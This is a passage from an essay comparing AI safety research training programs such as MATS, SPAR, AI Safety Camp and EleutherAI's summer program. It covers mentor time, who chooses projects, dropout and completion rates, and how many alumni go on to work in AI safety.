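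He blamed incentives more than hours, because fellows benefit more from a finished project that an employer can easily assess, even when their mentors want them to spend their time thinking. During his own three-month internship in 2017, he mostly just thought about AI safety. He had only some blog posts to show for it, but he believed it had helped him think more deeply afterwards. For his most recent group of fellows, he chose people who seemed happy to work that way without feeling pressure to produce something. An applicant with no technical background said it had been very hard to find a MATS mentor who would support open-ended thinking, because most seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses.

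The MATS leader had already defended this emphasis. He said that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out experiments well, and that many of them believe fellows can learn research judgement and strategy on the job. He considered that a strength of the program. He also expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over some of the experimental work.

If the critic is right, extra hours alone won't make projects deeper. A fellow who needs a job in four months has good reason to choose a safe experiment and use the extra hours to polish it. A part-time participant with a secure job could take a bigger risk, although many join these programs because they want something to show employers. In 2023, one AI Safety Camp team set out to study variations on an algorithm for AI systems that pursue their goals less aggressively. According to AI Safety Camp, the team instead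 spent most of its time on the philosophical foundations and published a post on its findings.

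## Contact with mentors and other researchers

During a project, newcomers need help choosing a problem and noticing their mistakes. They also pick up what other researchers know and think, and meet people who may later recommend or hire them. In both full-time and part-time programs, much of this happens in a weekly meeting with a mentor. Residential fellows also spend their days among other fellows, other mentors and visiting researchers.

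### Who chooses the problem

Part-time participants usually join a project after someone else has chosen the problem. SPAR mentors propose a project and then pick mentees for it. At AI Safety Camp, a research lead with some research experience proposes the project, selects the team and guides the work. In earlier camps, teams chose their own topics. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an essay based on interviews with participants and mentors, suggests that the camp probably changed this because some teams had picked poor projects and run into trouble.

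Full-time fellows often have more say over their research direction. When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 fellows, about a quarter had complete control. Another quarter picked from a list or worked on a project their mentor assigned, and the rest were somewhere in between.

For summer 2026, MATS described a large group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations who share a pool of fellows. Dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week testing the ideas before they submit their preferences. Fellows learn something that week about why promising ideas fail, which SPAR mentees have less chance to learn. But the testing takes 40 hours, or a month of work for someone doing 10 hours a week, so part-time programs have good reason to choose projects in advance.

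Distance may also affect who does the conceptual work. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), a study of scientific teams, found that on-site teams involved less established researchers in conceptual work, while remote teams mostly gave them technical tasks. SPAR seems to divide work in a similar way to the remote teams, but its mentors would still set the research question if everyone worked in the same room.

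### How much time mentors give

SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. In its call for fall 2025 mentors, SPAR expected 2 to 15 hours, depending on how many mentees a mentor took and how closely the mentor wanted to supervise them. The table shows each participant's share if the mentor divides the time equally.

| Mentor's hours a week | One participant | Three participants | Five participants |
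|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 40 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 10 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 15 | 15 hours | 5 hours | 3 hours |

These shares are only a rough guide to contact, because mentors spend some of their hours reading drafts and planning, while every member gets the full hour of a one-hour team meeting. On its older page for mentors, SPAR recommended a weekly team meeting and an individual meeting with each mentee every week or two. With five mentees, a one-hour team meeting each week and half an hour with each person every two weeks would average 2 hours 15 minutes a week, so a mentor who gives only 2 hours couldn't keep to that schedule.

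*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) gives the best comparable figure for a full-time program. Fellows estimated that their mentors spent a median of 2 hours a week communicating with each of them, and an average of 3. A SPAR mentor with three mentees would need 6 hours a week to match the median, which is well within SPAR's range. MATS promises less than the median, with at least one hour a week plus messages on Slack.

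Part-time participants can get more mentor time per hour of research. A mentee who works 10 hours a week and gets 40 minutes with a mentor has one mentor hour for every 15 hours of research, while a fellow who gets 2 hours in a 40-hour week has one for every 20. The fellow still gets more mentor time in total, about 20 hours in a ten-week program compared with fewer than nine in three months at SPAR. The total matters for anything a beginner needs explained once, such as how to design a fair experiment, because the explanation takes just as long for someone who works part-time.

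An hour with one mentor may also be much more useful than an hour with another. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and did not require mentoring experience for fall 2025. Some of its mentors are considerably more senior, and its spring 2026 mentors came from organisations including Google DeepMind, RAND and Apollo Research. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

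*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* similarly found, through interviews, that participants got surprisingly little from mentors who didn't put in many hours. Those mentors gave occasional advice and proofread the final report, while the team made the decisions. The interviews predate the current arrangement, in which a research lead guides each project from the start.

### Problems that mentors don't see

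Even a generous mentor may not hear about a problem in time. MATS mentors help decide who gets an extension, so fellows have a reason to hide that they are stuck. SPAR mentees who hope for a reference have a similar reason.

MATS deals with this partly through its research managers, who check in with fellows and can pass concerns on to mentors. One mentor told Rocket and colleagues that these reports had revealed small problems that the mentor would otherwise have caught much later or not at all. The median fellow estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 10%. This is a guess, since fellows never experienced the program without research management, though the mentors' median estimate for their own work was also 10%.

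SPAR requires mentees to write regular reports. These can show that a project has stalled, but a mentee may be reluctant to write that the mentor is the problem. Mentees could instead tell the research managers whom Kairos plans to hire.

### Peers, introductions and references

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Through the program, 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the types of connection MATS asked about.

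Mentors may still matter more than peers to the people who benefit most from mentorship. In winter 2023–24, 38% of MATS fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and about 31% chose their peers.

Much of what peers provide is hard to schedule. One alum described learning about the field as "an osmosis process" through seminars, parties and conversations with peers and other mentors. Another said that researchers they met during MATS had since asked them for things like comments on drafts. Formal events seem to have contributed less. The median winter 2023–24 fellow attributed a small portion of the program's value to seminars and to connections beyond peers and mentors, but a significant portion to the office.

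Newcomers placed near established researchers may still not talk to them. A lunch at FAR Labs, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, disappointed fellows because there were too many fellows for the number of people who worked there. They rated EA Global, a conference for people interested in effective altruism, highest among the networking events. Part-time participants who can afford the trip can also meet people at conferences.

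Holton and Yagudin (2024) surveyed 24 AI Safety Camp participants for *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. The median respondent had interacted with five other camp members after the camp, and several had interacted with 10 to 15. Two respondents mentioned new AI safety collaborations, unrelated to their camp projects, with people they had met at the camp.

These results don't show which program creates stronger networks. MATS asked alumni to rate parts of the program and say what kinds of people they had met, whereas Holton and Yagudin counted later contacts. The median winter 2023–24 MATS fellow finished the program knowing five more professionals, in or outside MATS, whom they could ask for advice or support than when they started. The median camp respondent also felt comfortable contacting five people, but that count could include people they already knew. The camp survey covered every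 camp, including those held in person, so it can't show how many contacts people make online.

SPAR ends each round with a Demo Day, its main event for introductions, which representatives of AI safety organisations attend. Kairos has held it online, with more than 90 projects on display. SPAR says many mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them, but gives no figures.

A SPAR mentee may have only their mentor to ask for a reference, because nobody else with experience has followed the work closely. A MATS fellow may also be able to ask a co-mentor or research manager who knows the project well. The mentor's employer could matter too, since MATS mentors more often rank applicants who have a reference from an AI safety organisation. A mentee can get such a reference from a mentor at Apollo Research, but perhaps not from one who is a PhD student.

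### Separating hours from place

Some full-time participants work remotely, and some part-time participants work in person with colleagues. Ten of the 60 MATS fellows in summer 2023 worked remotely, as did about 45% of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension. Anthropic's remote fellows can have the same weekly research meetings and Slack discussions as other fellows, but they don't share a workspace with other AI safety researchers. Even fellows who live in Berkeley may have a mentor who works elsewhere. A student who spends 10 hours a week on a SPAR project may work in a university lab with friends who study similar problems.

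There is little evidence from within AI safety on the effect of location alone. Rocket and colleagues report that remote fellows gained fewer professional connections than those on site, but only five of the 63 fellows that winter were fully remote. A fellow from the previous summer said that without MATS they would have interned remotely with the same mentor, in "a much worse environment", and might have achieved nothing. That comparison keeps the mentor the same, but it is one person's guess.

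Better evidence comes from software engineering. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied engineers at a large American company between 2019 and 2024. The company closed its offices in 2020 and called people back in 2022 and 2023. These changes affected teams in one location more than teams already spread across several, so the researchers could compare how the two groups' work changed.

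Sitting near teammates increased the feedback engineers received on their code by 18.3% and improved the code's quality. Younger and newer employees gained the most, while experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. Residential fellows resemble the newer engineers, so being close to experienced researchers probably helps them but slows those researchers' own work. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a three-month research project.

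Remote programs can still work well. *Comparing undergraduate research experiences before, during, and after the COVID-19 quarantine* followed a four-week summer program that ran in person in 2019, remotely in 2020 and as a hybrid in 2021. Students' ratings of their research ability, sense of belonging and relationship with their mentor rose over the program despite the changes in format. With only 26 to 34 students a year, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the formats. The AI Safety Camp participants in the interviews tended to think they would prefer working remotely, although they hadn't tried both.

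Remote and residential fellowships may differ less in mentoring than in contact with peers. A remote fellow can have as many mentor meetings as a residential fellow in Berkeley but has to arrange most other conversations.

### Short periods in person

A part-time program can provide some of this contact without asking participants to move. MARS, for example, opens with a week in Cambridge. For the 2025 round, its organisers at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub expected mentors to spend about 10 hours with their teams that week and then hold weekly check-ins until late September. If each check-in lasted an hour, the first week would account for nearly half of a mentor's total time with the team.

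It makes sense to concentrate contact with mentors in an in-person opening week, because a misunderstanding about the research question can waste months of evenings. The organisers say that mentors and participants in earlier rounds thought the week gave projects momentum, but they haven't compared those projects with similar ones that started online. Mentors who couldn't attend could still take part.

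Kairos wrote in 2026 that short in-person workshops seem to be the best way it knows to get people who have already encountered AI safety to move into full-time work. It runs the Global Challenges Project, a series of three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, and expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026.

If Kairos is right, many people who hesitate to change careers may need a few days with others who are making the change more than another research project. But a workshop is too short to teach someone how to do research, so it can't replace a project for someone who still lacks the skills to get hired.

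Kairos has an interest in the claim, since it runs these workshops and is hiring a team to expand them. It was more cautious when it announced that it was taking them over, saying that a workshop cost about as much per participant as SPAR and that its impact on participants was within an order of magnitude of SPAR's, which could mean anything from a tenth of the impact to ten times as much. Kairos didn't publish a comparison of the two programs alongside its newer judgement, and people who give up three days for a workshop may already be close to changing careers.

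## Completion and dropout

A participant who leaves in week four misses most of the mentoring, and the rest of the team has to take over their work or abandon it. Few programs publish how often this happens, and those that do count different things. Organisers can count participants still active at the end, projects still running, final reports submitted, or teams that keep working afterwards.

Counts of participants who stay, projects that submit a report, and teams that continue afterward can differ a lot within one program. A team that loses two of its four members may still submit its report on time. Another may keep all four but never finish a report, or submit a good one and then disband.

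BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety. On its March 2024 alignment course, 71% of participants attended session eight and 36% completed a project. On the June course, attendance at session eight fell to 67%, but project completion rose to 50%. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) suggests that attendance fell because a new session had made the course a week longer.

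Participants sometimes neglect a report while still engaged in the program. In summer 2023, MATS required a written research plan halfway through the program. Some fellows paid little attention to it because they weren't going to apply for an extension or already had funding, and some mentors told fellows to get on with their research instead.

### EleutherAI's summer program

The clearest completion figures for an online research program come from EleutherAI's Summer of Open AI Research in 2025. The organisers expected about 100 applications and got more than 500 in two weeks. They accepted 142 people, of whom 99 (70%) were still active at the end. Ten of the 12 projects (83%) survived, and the other two stopped after the first week. The program led to at least four workshop papers, most of them not about safety.

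The 2025 program ran throughout August, according to EleutherAI's call for applications, *Summer of Open Science*. EleutherAI doesn't give weekly hours for that year. *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026) describes the next edition, which lasts five weeks and asks for 6 to 20–30 hours a week, depending on the project. If the 2025 projects were similar, most participants could have fitted them around a job or a degree, but some would have been working close to full-time.

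The two closed projects may explain much of the dropout. The average project had about 12 people, so two would have had about 24. If all 24 left the program, they were more than half of the 43 dropouts, and 84% of the other participants stayed. EleutherAI doesn't say how large the closed projects were or whether their members joined other teams.

A 70% completion rate is also less impressive over one month than over three. EleutherAI's program lost an average of about 8% of its remaining participants each week, and at that pace only 38% would have been left after 12 weeks. The real figure would probably have been higher, because the two projects closed so early, but 70% is still a poor forecast for a three-month program. The organisers found the completion rate surprisingly good and expected a lower one in 2026.

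### The MATS extension

None of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 MATS extension left early. They all worked full-time, and the extension lasted almost four times as long as EleutherAI's program.

The difference between 70% and 100% still can't be credited to full-time work, because MATS had selected these fellows twice. It admitted 15% of applicants to the main program in winter 2023–24, and 50 of the 63 fellows then applied for the extension. By then, their mentors had watched them work for ten weeks, and MATS also considered whether they had secured outside funding. Fellows who had lost interest could choose not to apply. EleutherAI's figure, by contrast, is based on everyone it admitted, including people who found out in the first week that they had no time.

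The sample is also small. If each of the 36 fellows had an 8% chance of leaving, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all of them stayed. Some fellows who stayed had trouble with motivation and productivity, which a completion rate doesn't measure.

Nearly half of these fellows worked remotely, so remote work alone doesn't make people leave, at least when they have funding and have already spent ten weeks on the project.

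### Programs that publish no completion rate

SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MARS do not appear to have published completion rates for individual participants, and MATS does not appear to have published them for any of its main cohorts. There are other figures for SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MATS that are easy to mistake for completion rates.

MATS had 69 fellows in its training phase in summer 2023 and 60 in the research phase that followed. This 13% decrease may not all be dropout, because some mentors had decided in advance to select again after the training. The next winter, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took 30 people into his training phase and kept ten. Rocket and colleagues report that 56 of that winter's 63 fellows filled in the final survey. The other seven may have left or just not answered.

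All fourteen teams in the 2023 AI Safety Camp presented their findings at the final online weekend (AI Safety Camp, 2023). This suggests that every project survived, but it doesn't show how many people were still on each team. For the 2024 camp, AI Safety Camp reported how many people took part but not how many finished.

SPAR requires reports, including a final one, so it should know which projects reached the end. If the reports list who is still contributing, it could probably work out individual completion too. The individual completion rate would be one of the most useful figures SPAR could publish for prospective mentees, because someone joining a team of four has good reason to care whether the other three will stay.

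### How small weekly losses affect a team

If each participant has a 3% chance of leaving in any given week, the chance of staying for 12 weeks is 0.97^12, or about 69%. Hardly anyone would notice this risk in a single week, but nearly a third of participants would leave over a typical program. At the same rate, the MATS extension would have lost about 14 of its 36 fellows.

The team loses less work than this suggests, because most people who drop out do some work before they leave. If people leave only at the end of a week, a participant in this example works for 10.2 of the 12 weeks on average. A team of four at 10 hours a week would put in about 408 hours instead of 480, a loss of 15%. The real loss is larger, because those who stay have to learn what those who left were doing.

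Whether the project survives depends on how many people it needs. The table shows the chance that at least three members stay to the end, for two values of each member's probability of staying.

| Team size at the start | Each person stays with probability 70% | Each person stays with probability 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 86% |
| 4 | 65% | 99% |
| 5 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

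If each member of a four-person project has a 70% chance of staying, a project that needs three people fails about a third of the time. If each has a 95% chance, it almost never fails. When one person is enough to write up the project, even a 70% chance of staying leaves at least one member 99% of the time. A program could therefore lose 30% of its participants and still receive a final report from nearly every project, so SPAR's mandatory reports would be weak evidence about dropout unless they also tracked individuals.

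All of this assumes that people leave independently, and they probably don't. Students at the same university have exams in the same week. When one person leaves, the others have more to do and may start to wonder whether the project is worth it. If a mentor loses interest, the whole team may leave.

At the extreme, four teammates might either all stay or all leave. With a 70% chance of staying, the team would keep at least three members 70% of the time, slightly more often than if members left independently. But it would lose everyone 30% of the time instead of less than 1%. EleutherAI's closed projects look more like this extreme. If their participants had left independently, each with a 30% chance, a given 12-person team would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing every member.

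The weekly risk of dropping out probably isn't constant. Some people never really start, and others leave when a deadline arrives. A program that loses 20% of its people in the first week can still rearrange its teams, which is much harder in week nine.

### Courses that break the pattern

Across two training courses, paid, full-time participants were more likely to drop out than unpaid, part-time ones. Participants in both courses spent most of their time learning existing material, so the courses are only roughly comparable to research programs.

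ML Safety Scholars was a ten-week online course that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran in summer 2022, mainly for undergraduates. The expected workload was 30 to 40 hours a week, and students received a stipend. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (Woodside, 2022) reports that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out, a completion rate of 61%. Students could graduate without doing the final project, but they received $500 less.

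The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) met on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. Outside the project phase, participants spent about 11 hours a week on the program, including an average of nearly three and a half hours of study between Saturdays. They weren't paid, and each had to put down a deposit of 150 Australian dollars. Even so, 19 of the 21 finished, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. To finish, they had to attend at least ten of the 14 Saturdays and complete a project.

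The next table compares these courses with the two research programs. The last column shows each result as an average weekly loss because the programs differ so much in length.

| Program | Schedule | Pay and place | What counts as finishing | Finished | Average weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | Full-time, nearly 4 months | Funded; office or remote | Not leaving early | 36 of 36 (100%) | 0% |
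| TARA, 2025 | About 11 hours a week, 14 weeks | Unpaid, with a deposit; in person | 10 of 14 sessions and a project | 19 of 21 (90%) | 0.7% |
| EleutherAI, 2025 | Hours not published, one month | Unpaid; online | Still active at the end | 99 of 142 (70%) | 8% |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | 30–40 hours a week, 10 weeks | Paid; online | Graduating, with or without a final project | 63 of 104 (61%) | 5% |

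Neither longer hours nor pay is consistently associated with completion. TARA's main advantage may have been its weekly in-person meetings, but its participants also included software engineers and academic researchers, who may be better than first-year undergraduates at judging what they can take on. The four programs in the table differ in at least five ways, so we can't tell from it which difference matters.

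A better test would compare completion rates for the same program offered at two speeds. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course comes close, since participants can cover the same material in six days at five hours a day or in six weeks at five hours a week. BlueDot doesn't appear to have published separate completion rates for the two versions. Even if it had, the comparison could be skewed because participants choose their own version, and the results might not apply to a three-month research project, which is much harder to finish than a 30-hour course.

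The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp ran full-time and part-time tracks together in summer 2025, with about half the participants on each. It lasted five weeks online and one week in person. Its organisers aimed to lose no more than a third of the group, a rate that people who had run similar programs called respectable. They met this target, as all 13 people with offers accepted and the final cohort was 12. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* doesn't explain the difference or split the figures by track. Participants gave ten project presentations, but some worked in pairs, so more than ten people may have finished.

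The part-time participants also had less to do. The full-time track covered the whole course, while one of the organisers met each part-time participant to choose the parts that would help them most. If participants in both tracks finished at the same rate, it would be partly because the part-time track was shorter.

### Why people leave

Woodside's report has the most detailed list of reasons for dropping out. Of the 41 students who dropped out of ML Safety Scholars, 13 gave personal, family or health reasons and 12 wanted to spend the time on other things. Eight found the material harder or more time-consuming than expected. Another eight had plagiarised, and four never submitted the first assignment or contacted the staff. Only three mentioned work or school. Students could give more than one reason, and six gave none.

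Exams and deadlines should matter more in part-time programs, because participants have usually kept their other commitments. SPAR's spring 2026 round ran until May 16, when many students have final exams. A person who has to choose between a degree and an unpaid project will usually choose the degree. Full-time fellows are expected to have set aside their other commitments. But many ML Safety Scholars ticked a box to confirm that they had 30 to 40 hours a week and later told Woodside that they had thought the figure was an exaggeration.

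A full-time schedule can also be harder to keep when problems arise at home. In Woodside's analysis, the odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high for women as for men, though the estimate is imprecise. Women more often gave personal, family or health reasons for leaving. Some students who left suggested a lower-workload track for people with other commitments, which is roughly what part-time programs offer.

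Pay gives people a reason to stay and lets them turn down other work. AI Safety Camp calls stipends a "commitment device" and has budgeted $1,000 per team member when it can raise the money. For the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, an outside organisation offered grants to fellows who completed the program. A SPAR mentee who leaves partway through loses no income and has their evenings free again.

Pay can't be the whole explanation, though. About 35% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey on stipends said they would have taken part for free. The share among potential applicants is probably lower, because the alumni were answering after a program they had enjoyed, and people who needed a higher stipend may never have joined. Most ML Safety Scholars graduates wouldn't have taken the course without the stipend, but the other 41 participants didn't finish despite it. The stipend also attracted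 at least two people who seem to have planned from the start to plagiarise every assignment.

It is easier to drop out of a remote team. On the Finnish bootcamp, participants' time zones differed by up to 16 hours, and working in pairs "happened only a few times" although the organisers encouraged it. In ML Safety Scholars, some students kept their cameras and microphones off in discussion groups, so others had nobody to talk to. People probably feel less awkward about leaving teammates they have barely spoken to.

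Weak fit between a person and a project can also lead to dropout. A mentee may like the topic but not the daily work, which could be mostly debugging. Careful admission should catch some of these cases, though TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants without interviews and only two dropped out. Its organisers still want to use coding tests and interviews in future, partly to judge commitment.

### How programs keep people

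Several of the easier measures help by revealing problems. SPAR's midterm reports arrive while there are still weeks left to fix a stalled project, and weekly team meetings should make an absence obvious even sooner. But SPAR leaves each team to arrange its own meetings, and a team that is already falling apart may be the least likely to do so.

Organisers also have to act when they notice that a participant is struggling. One of the Finnish organisers found several participants very stressed. Most relaxed after a short conversation, and sometimes he cut part of the agreed workload. Cutting the workload seems sensible in a part-time program, where a participant who can spare only five hours for a few weeks could take a smaller task and come back after their exams. Woodside regretted not following up more actively with students who were falling behind.

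Clearer warnings about hours may prevent some dropout. Woodside proposed telling applicants that earlier students had not believed the stated workload and had been wrong. EleutherAI now lists the weekly hours for each project. Accurate hours will deter some applicants, but many of them would have dropped out anyway.

Unusually, TARA took a deposit from participants instead of paying them. They put in 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 if they finished. TARA had no comparison group without a deposit, so it's unclear whether this helped people finish. If it did, it probably worked mostly as a promise, because the sum is small. The weekly sessions seem to have mattered to participants, who on average put their chance of finishing the full curriculum on their own at 42%. That figure isn't directly comparable with TARA's 90% completion rate, because the full curriculum was longer than the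 course they took.

Each departure does less harm to a larger team, although a larger team doesn't prevent dropout. In the earlier example, going from four members to six raises the chance of keeping at least three from 65% to 93%. AI Safety Camp listed 23 team members for one project at its 2025 camp, on how AI models process numerical data. A team of that size could lose eight people and still have 15. But it would need far more coordination, and a member who contributes nothing could stay on the list without anyone minding.

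EleutherAI has partly done the opposite by limiting several of its 2026 projects to one or two people, compared with an average of 12 per project in 2025. If each person has a 70% chance of staying, a two-person project will lose everyone 9% of the time and a one-person project 30% of the time. But mentors can get to know one or two participants much better than 12, which may make people more likely to stay.

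### When leaving is useful

Dropping out is sometimes a good result for the person who leaves. Someone who learns after three weeks at 10 hours a week that they dislike research has spent 30 hours finding out, when they might otherwise have left a job or studied for a year first. Similarly, Woodside writes that many of the students who finished ML Safety Scholars but became less interested in safety research had joined to test their fit, and that some could contribute in other ways.

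This argument applies to only part of the dropout. In Woodside's list, at most 20 of the 41 gave a reason that could indicate a poor fit, either wanting to do other things or finding the course too hard or time-consuming. A student who leaves because a parent is ill hasn't learned whether research suits them, and might have been very good at it.

When people join a program to test it and then leave, they also affect others. EleutherAI turned away more than 350 applicants, some of whom would presumably have stayed if given the 43 places that others left. Teammates lose a colleague they had planned around, and the mentor has spent hours on someone who won't finish. Leaving does the least harm in the first week or two, so a short trial task before teams form would give people much of the same information with less disruption.

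Leaving a full-time program is harder than leaving a part-time one, because a fellow who quits may lose their income and housing at once and can't necessarily get their old job back. Some fellows probably stay to the end of a program that doesn't suit them. After its summer 2023 program, MATS thought that some of its fellows were unlikely to do safety research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and it planned to select more strictly. A program with a high completion rate can therefore include people who would have been better off leaving.

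## How many participants later work full-time on AI safety

Conversion means that a participant who was not working full-time on AI safety before a program does so afterward. Calculating a conversion rate requires deciding who counts as a participant, what counts as safety work, how long after the program to check, and whether to exclude people who already worked in the field.

The share of participants reported as working on AI safety can change a lot depending on who is counted and what counts as safety work. Suppose a program admits 100 people and 70 finish. A year later, 30 of the 70 have safety jobs and another 10 do independent safety research, while nobody who dropped out works on safety. Five of the 30 already had safety jobs when they applied. The organisers could truthfully say that 57% of the people who finished (40 of 70) work on AI safety. They could also count everyone they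 admitted, leave out independent research and exclude the five who were already in the field, which gives 25 of 95, or 26%.

The delay before counting matters most for full-time programs with extensions. Six months after the main program, most MATS fellows would still be on a funded extension, so they would be working full-time on safety whether or not any employer wanted to hire them. SPAR mentees have no standard extension and may have a year of university left, so an early count would probably exaggerate the difference between the two programs.

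Most published figures give the share of alumni who work in AI safety at some date. They include people who already worked in the field before joining a program, so they are not strictly conversion rates.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early to mid-2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four programs, or 46% of the total, answered a survey about their work. Of these, 78% said they worked on alignment, 49% as employees or interns and 29% as independent researchers. One respondent worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

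The 78% may be too high for alumni as a whole, since people whose careers are going well are probably more willing to answer. If none of the 85 or so people who didn't reply did any alignment work, the 56 respondents who did would be only 36% of all alumni. If half of the nonrespondents did, the share would be 63%. The true share was probably well above the 36% minimum, because busy researchers also ignore surveys.

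The two categories were also broad, and neither specified full-time work. When MATS asked alumni to describe their current work, one said they were in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, and another was doing a project at AI Safety Camp. A third was a postdoc who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS doesn't say which category each chose. The 49% figure is closer to the share with safety jobs, though it includes interns. If no other alumni had such jobs, the share among all alumni would be 22%.

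Some of those jobs may not have been new. After MATS, 54% of respondents applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details accepted an offer. If the people who gave no details accepted offers at the same rate, about 35% of respondents accepted an offer after interviews. The other respondents with jobs or internships may have founded an organisation, kept an earlier position or been hired without formal interviews.

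Independent research was often temporary. In January 2024, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in a reply to Holton and Yagudin that 63% of past fellows had applied for funding to work independently for at least four months immediately after the program, and that 85% of those had received it, which is just over half of all fellows. Some people from the summer 2023 program may still have been doing safety work on such a temporary grant when they answered the survey. One respondent, who had been applying for safety positions for years, had found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

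### After the spring 2024 extension

MATS got answers from 18 of the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension, either three or five months after it ended (MATS reports both figures). Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position of any kind. If none of the other 18 fellows were working full-time on safety, the rate for the whole group was 31%.

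Few of the 18 had the kind of job that most had hoped for. Six were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, and one had co-founded the safety organisation Decode Research. MATS counts one person at a technical safety organisation in its summary but about three at "established orgs" later, perhaps because the second count includes employers outside safety.

Most fellows had wanted to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do this and succeeded, although one person did join a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. Many fellows worried that they lacked the three to five years of engineering experience the top labs asked for. Others faced visa problems or lived far from the main hubs. MATS thought some of those without work had too few backup plans, and others weren't yet skilled enough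 or had trouble moving from supervised research into industry.

Even for fellows whom MATS had selected twice, a full-time fellowship did not reliably lead straight to a salaried safety job in 2024.

### Newer figures from MATS

In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. MATS's first six rounds had roughly 300 fellows in total, so 80% would be about 240 people. On that estimate, more than four in five alumni in the field worked for an organisation, compared with fewer than two in three in the 2024 survey. There may have been more jobs by 2025, and the older alumni had also had longer to find one.

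MATS still gave 80% for the same group in May 2026. It now reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026, a larger group, work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security".

The decrease could reflect a lower rate among newer alumni rather than older alumni leaving the field. Around the start of 2026, MATS reported a total of 446 fellows, about 150 more than in the first six rounds. If 80% of the older group still work in the field, an overall rate of 75% means that about 65% of the newer group do, though rounding could move that estimate by several points. Some of the newer alumni had only recently finished an extension, which could explain a lower rate.

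The 75% figure leaves out nearly 30% of the more than 630 researchers MATS counted in August 2026, because they joined too recently. Excluding people who are still in the program or have just left it is reasonable, but someone who joins now will enter a different job market from the one faced by most of the alumni included in the figure.

MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at either percentage. In 2024, it said it was looking up where each alumnus worked because the survey was incomplete, so the newer figures may come from that search. A search would be better than a survey that fewer than half of alumni answered, but MATS has not published how many people it found, how it treated those it couldn't find, or whether part-time work counted.

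The 75% figure also counts any alumni who were already in the field. Kidd wrote that MATS puts more emphasis on speeding up people who might enter AI safety anyway than on converting people, and that some applicants have done safety research before. If 20 of every 100 alumni already worked full-time on safety and all of them stayed, then 55 of the other 80 moved into it, a conversion rate of 69%. The real adjustment could be larger or smaller, because MATS doesn't publish how many alumni already worked full-time on safety.

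The 2025 alumni survey by MATS can't settle these questions either, because its summaries of where respondents work don't agree with each other.

### Alumni of nine fellowships

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. He estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

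Clay describes the figure as directional. He used AI tools to extract the data and then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. He told a reader that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it". Switching from a strict to a loose definition could change the figure by several percentage points. For example, Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some observers would count a few of those jobs as safety work, while others would say the people in them make the problem worse.

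The sample probably overstates the rate. It includes current participants, who are in the field by default and would raise the 80% if Clay counted them. Clay estimates that the profiles cover at most half of all alumni, and people who left AI safety have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. If the profiles cover exactly half and none of the missing alumni work on safety, the rate would be 40%. About 11% of the people in the dataset had gone on to another fellowship, and some may still have been in it when Clay checked.

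Clay noted that MATS found a similar share among its alumni. This is weak confirmation, because 218 of his 647 profiles belong to MATS fellows. The dataset also includes 52 people from Apart, whose fellowship is part-time. Clay has not published a rate for each program, so it is unclear from his 80% figure whether Apart's alumni stay in the field as often as those from full-time fellowships.

### AI Safety Camp

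The most detailed evidence on a part-time program comes from Holton and Yagudin, who studied AI Safety Camp for the consultancy Arb Research. The camp's organisers commissioned the study and could comment on it before publication, and Arb's two directors had attended the camp. Arb disclosed all of this and described Holton's investigation as independent.

To avoid depending on who answered a survey, Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting papers from the camp project or follow-up work on it.

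Unlike MATS's figures, this measure compares participants before and after the camp, but it tracks publications instead of jobs. It would include a participant who wrote one AI paper during a PhD and then went into banking, but not an engineer who moved to a safety team and never published. One camp alumnus went from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, a career change that a search for papers could easily miss. The 21 may also include people whose papers had nothing to do with safety. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left only eight people, a group more relevant to what the camp caused.

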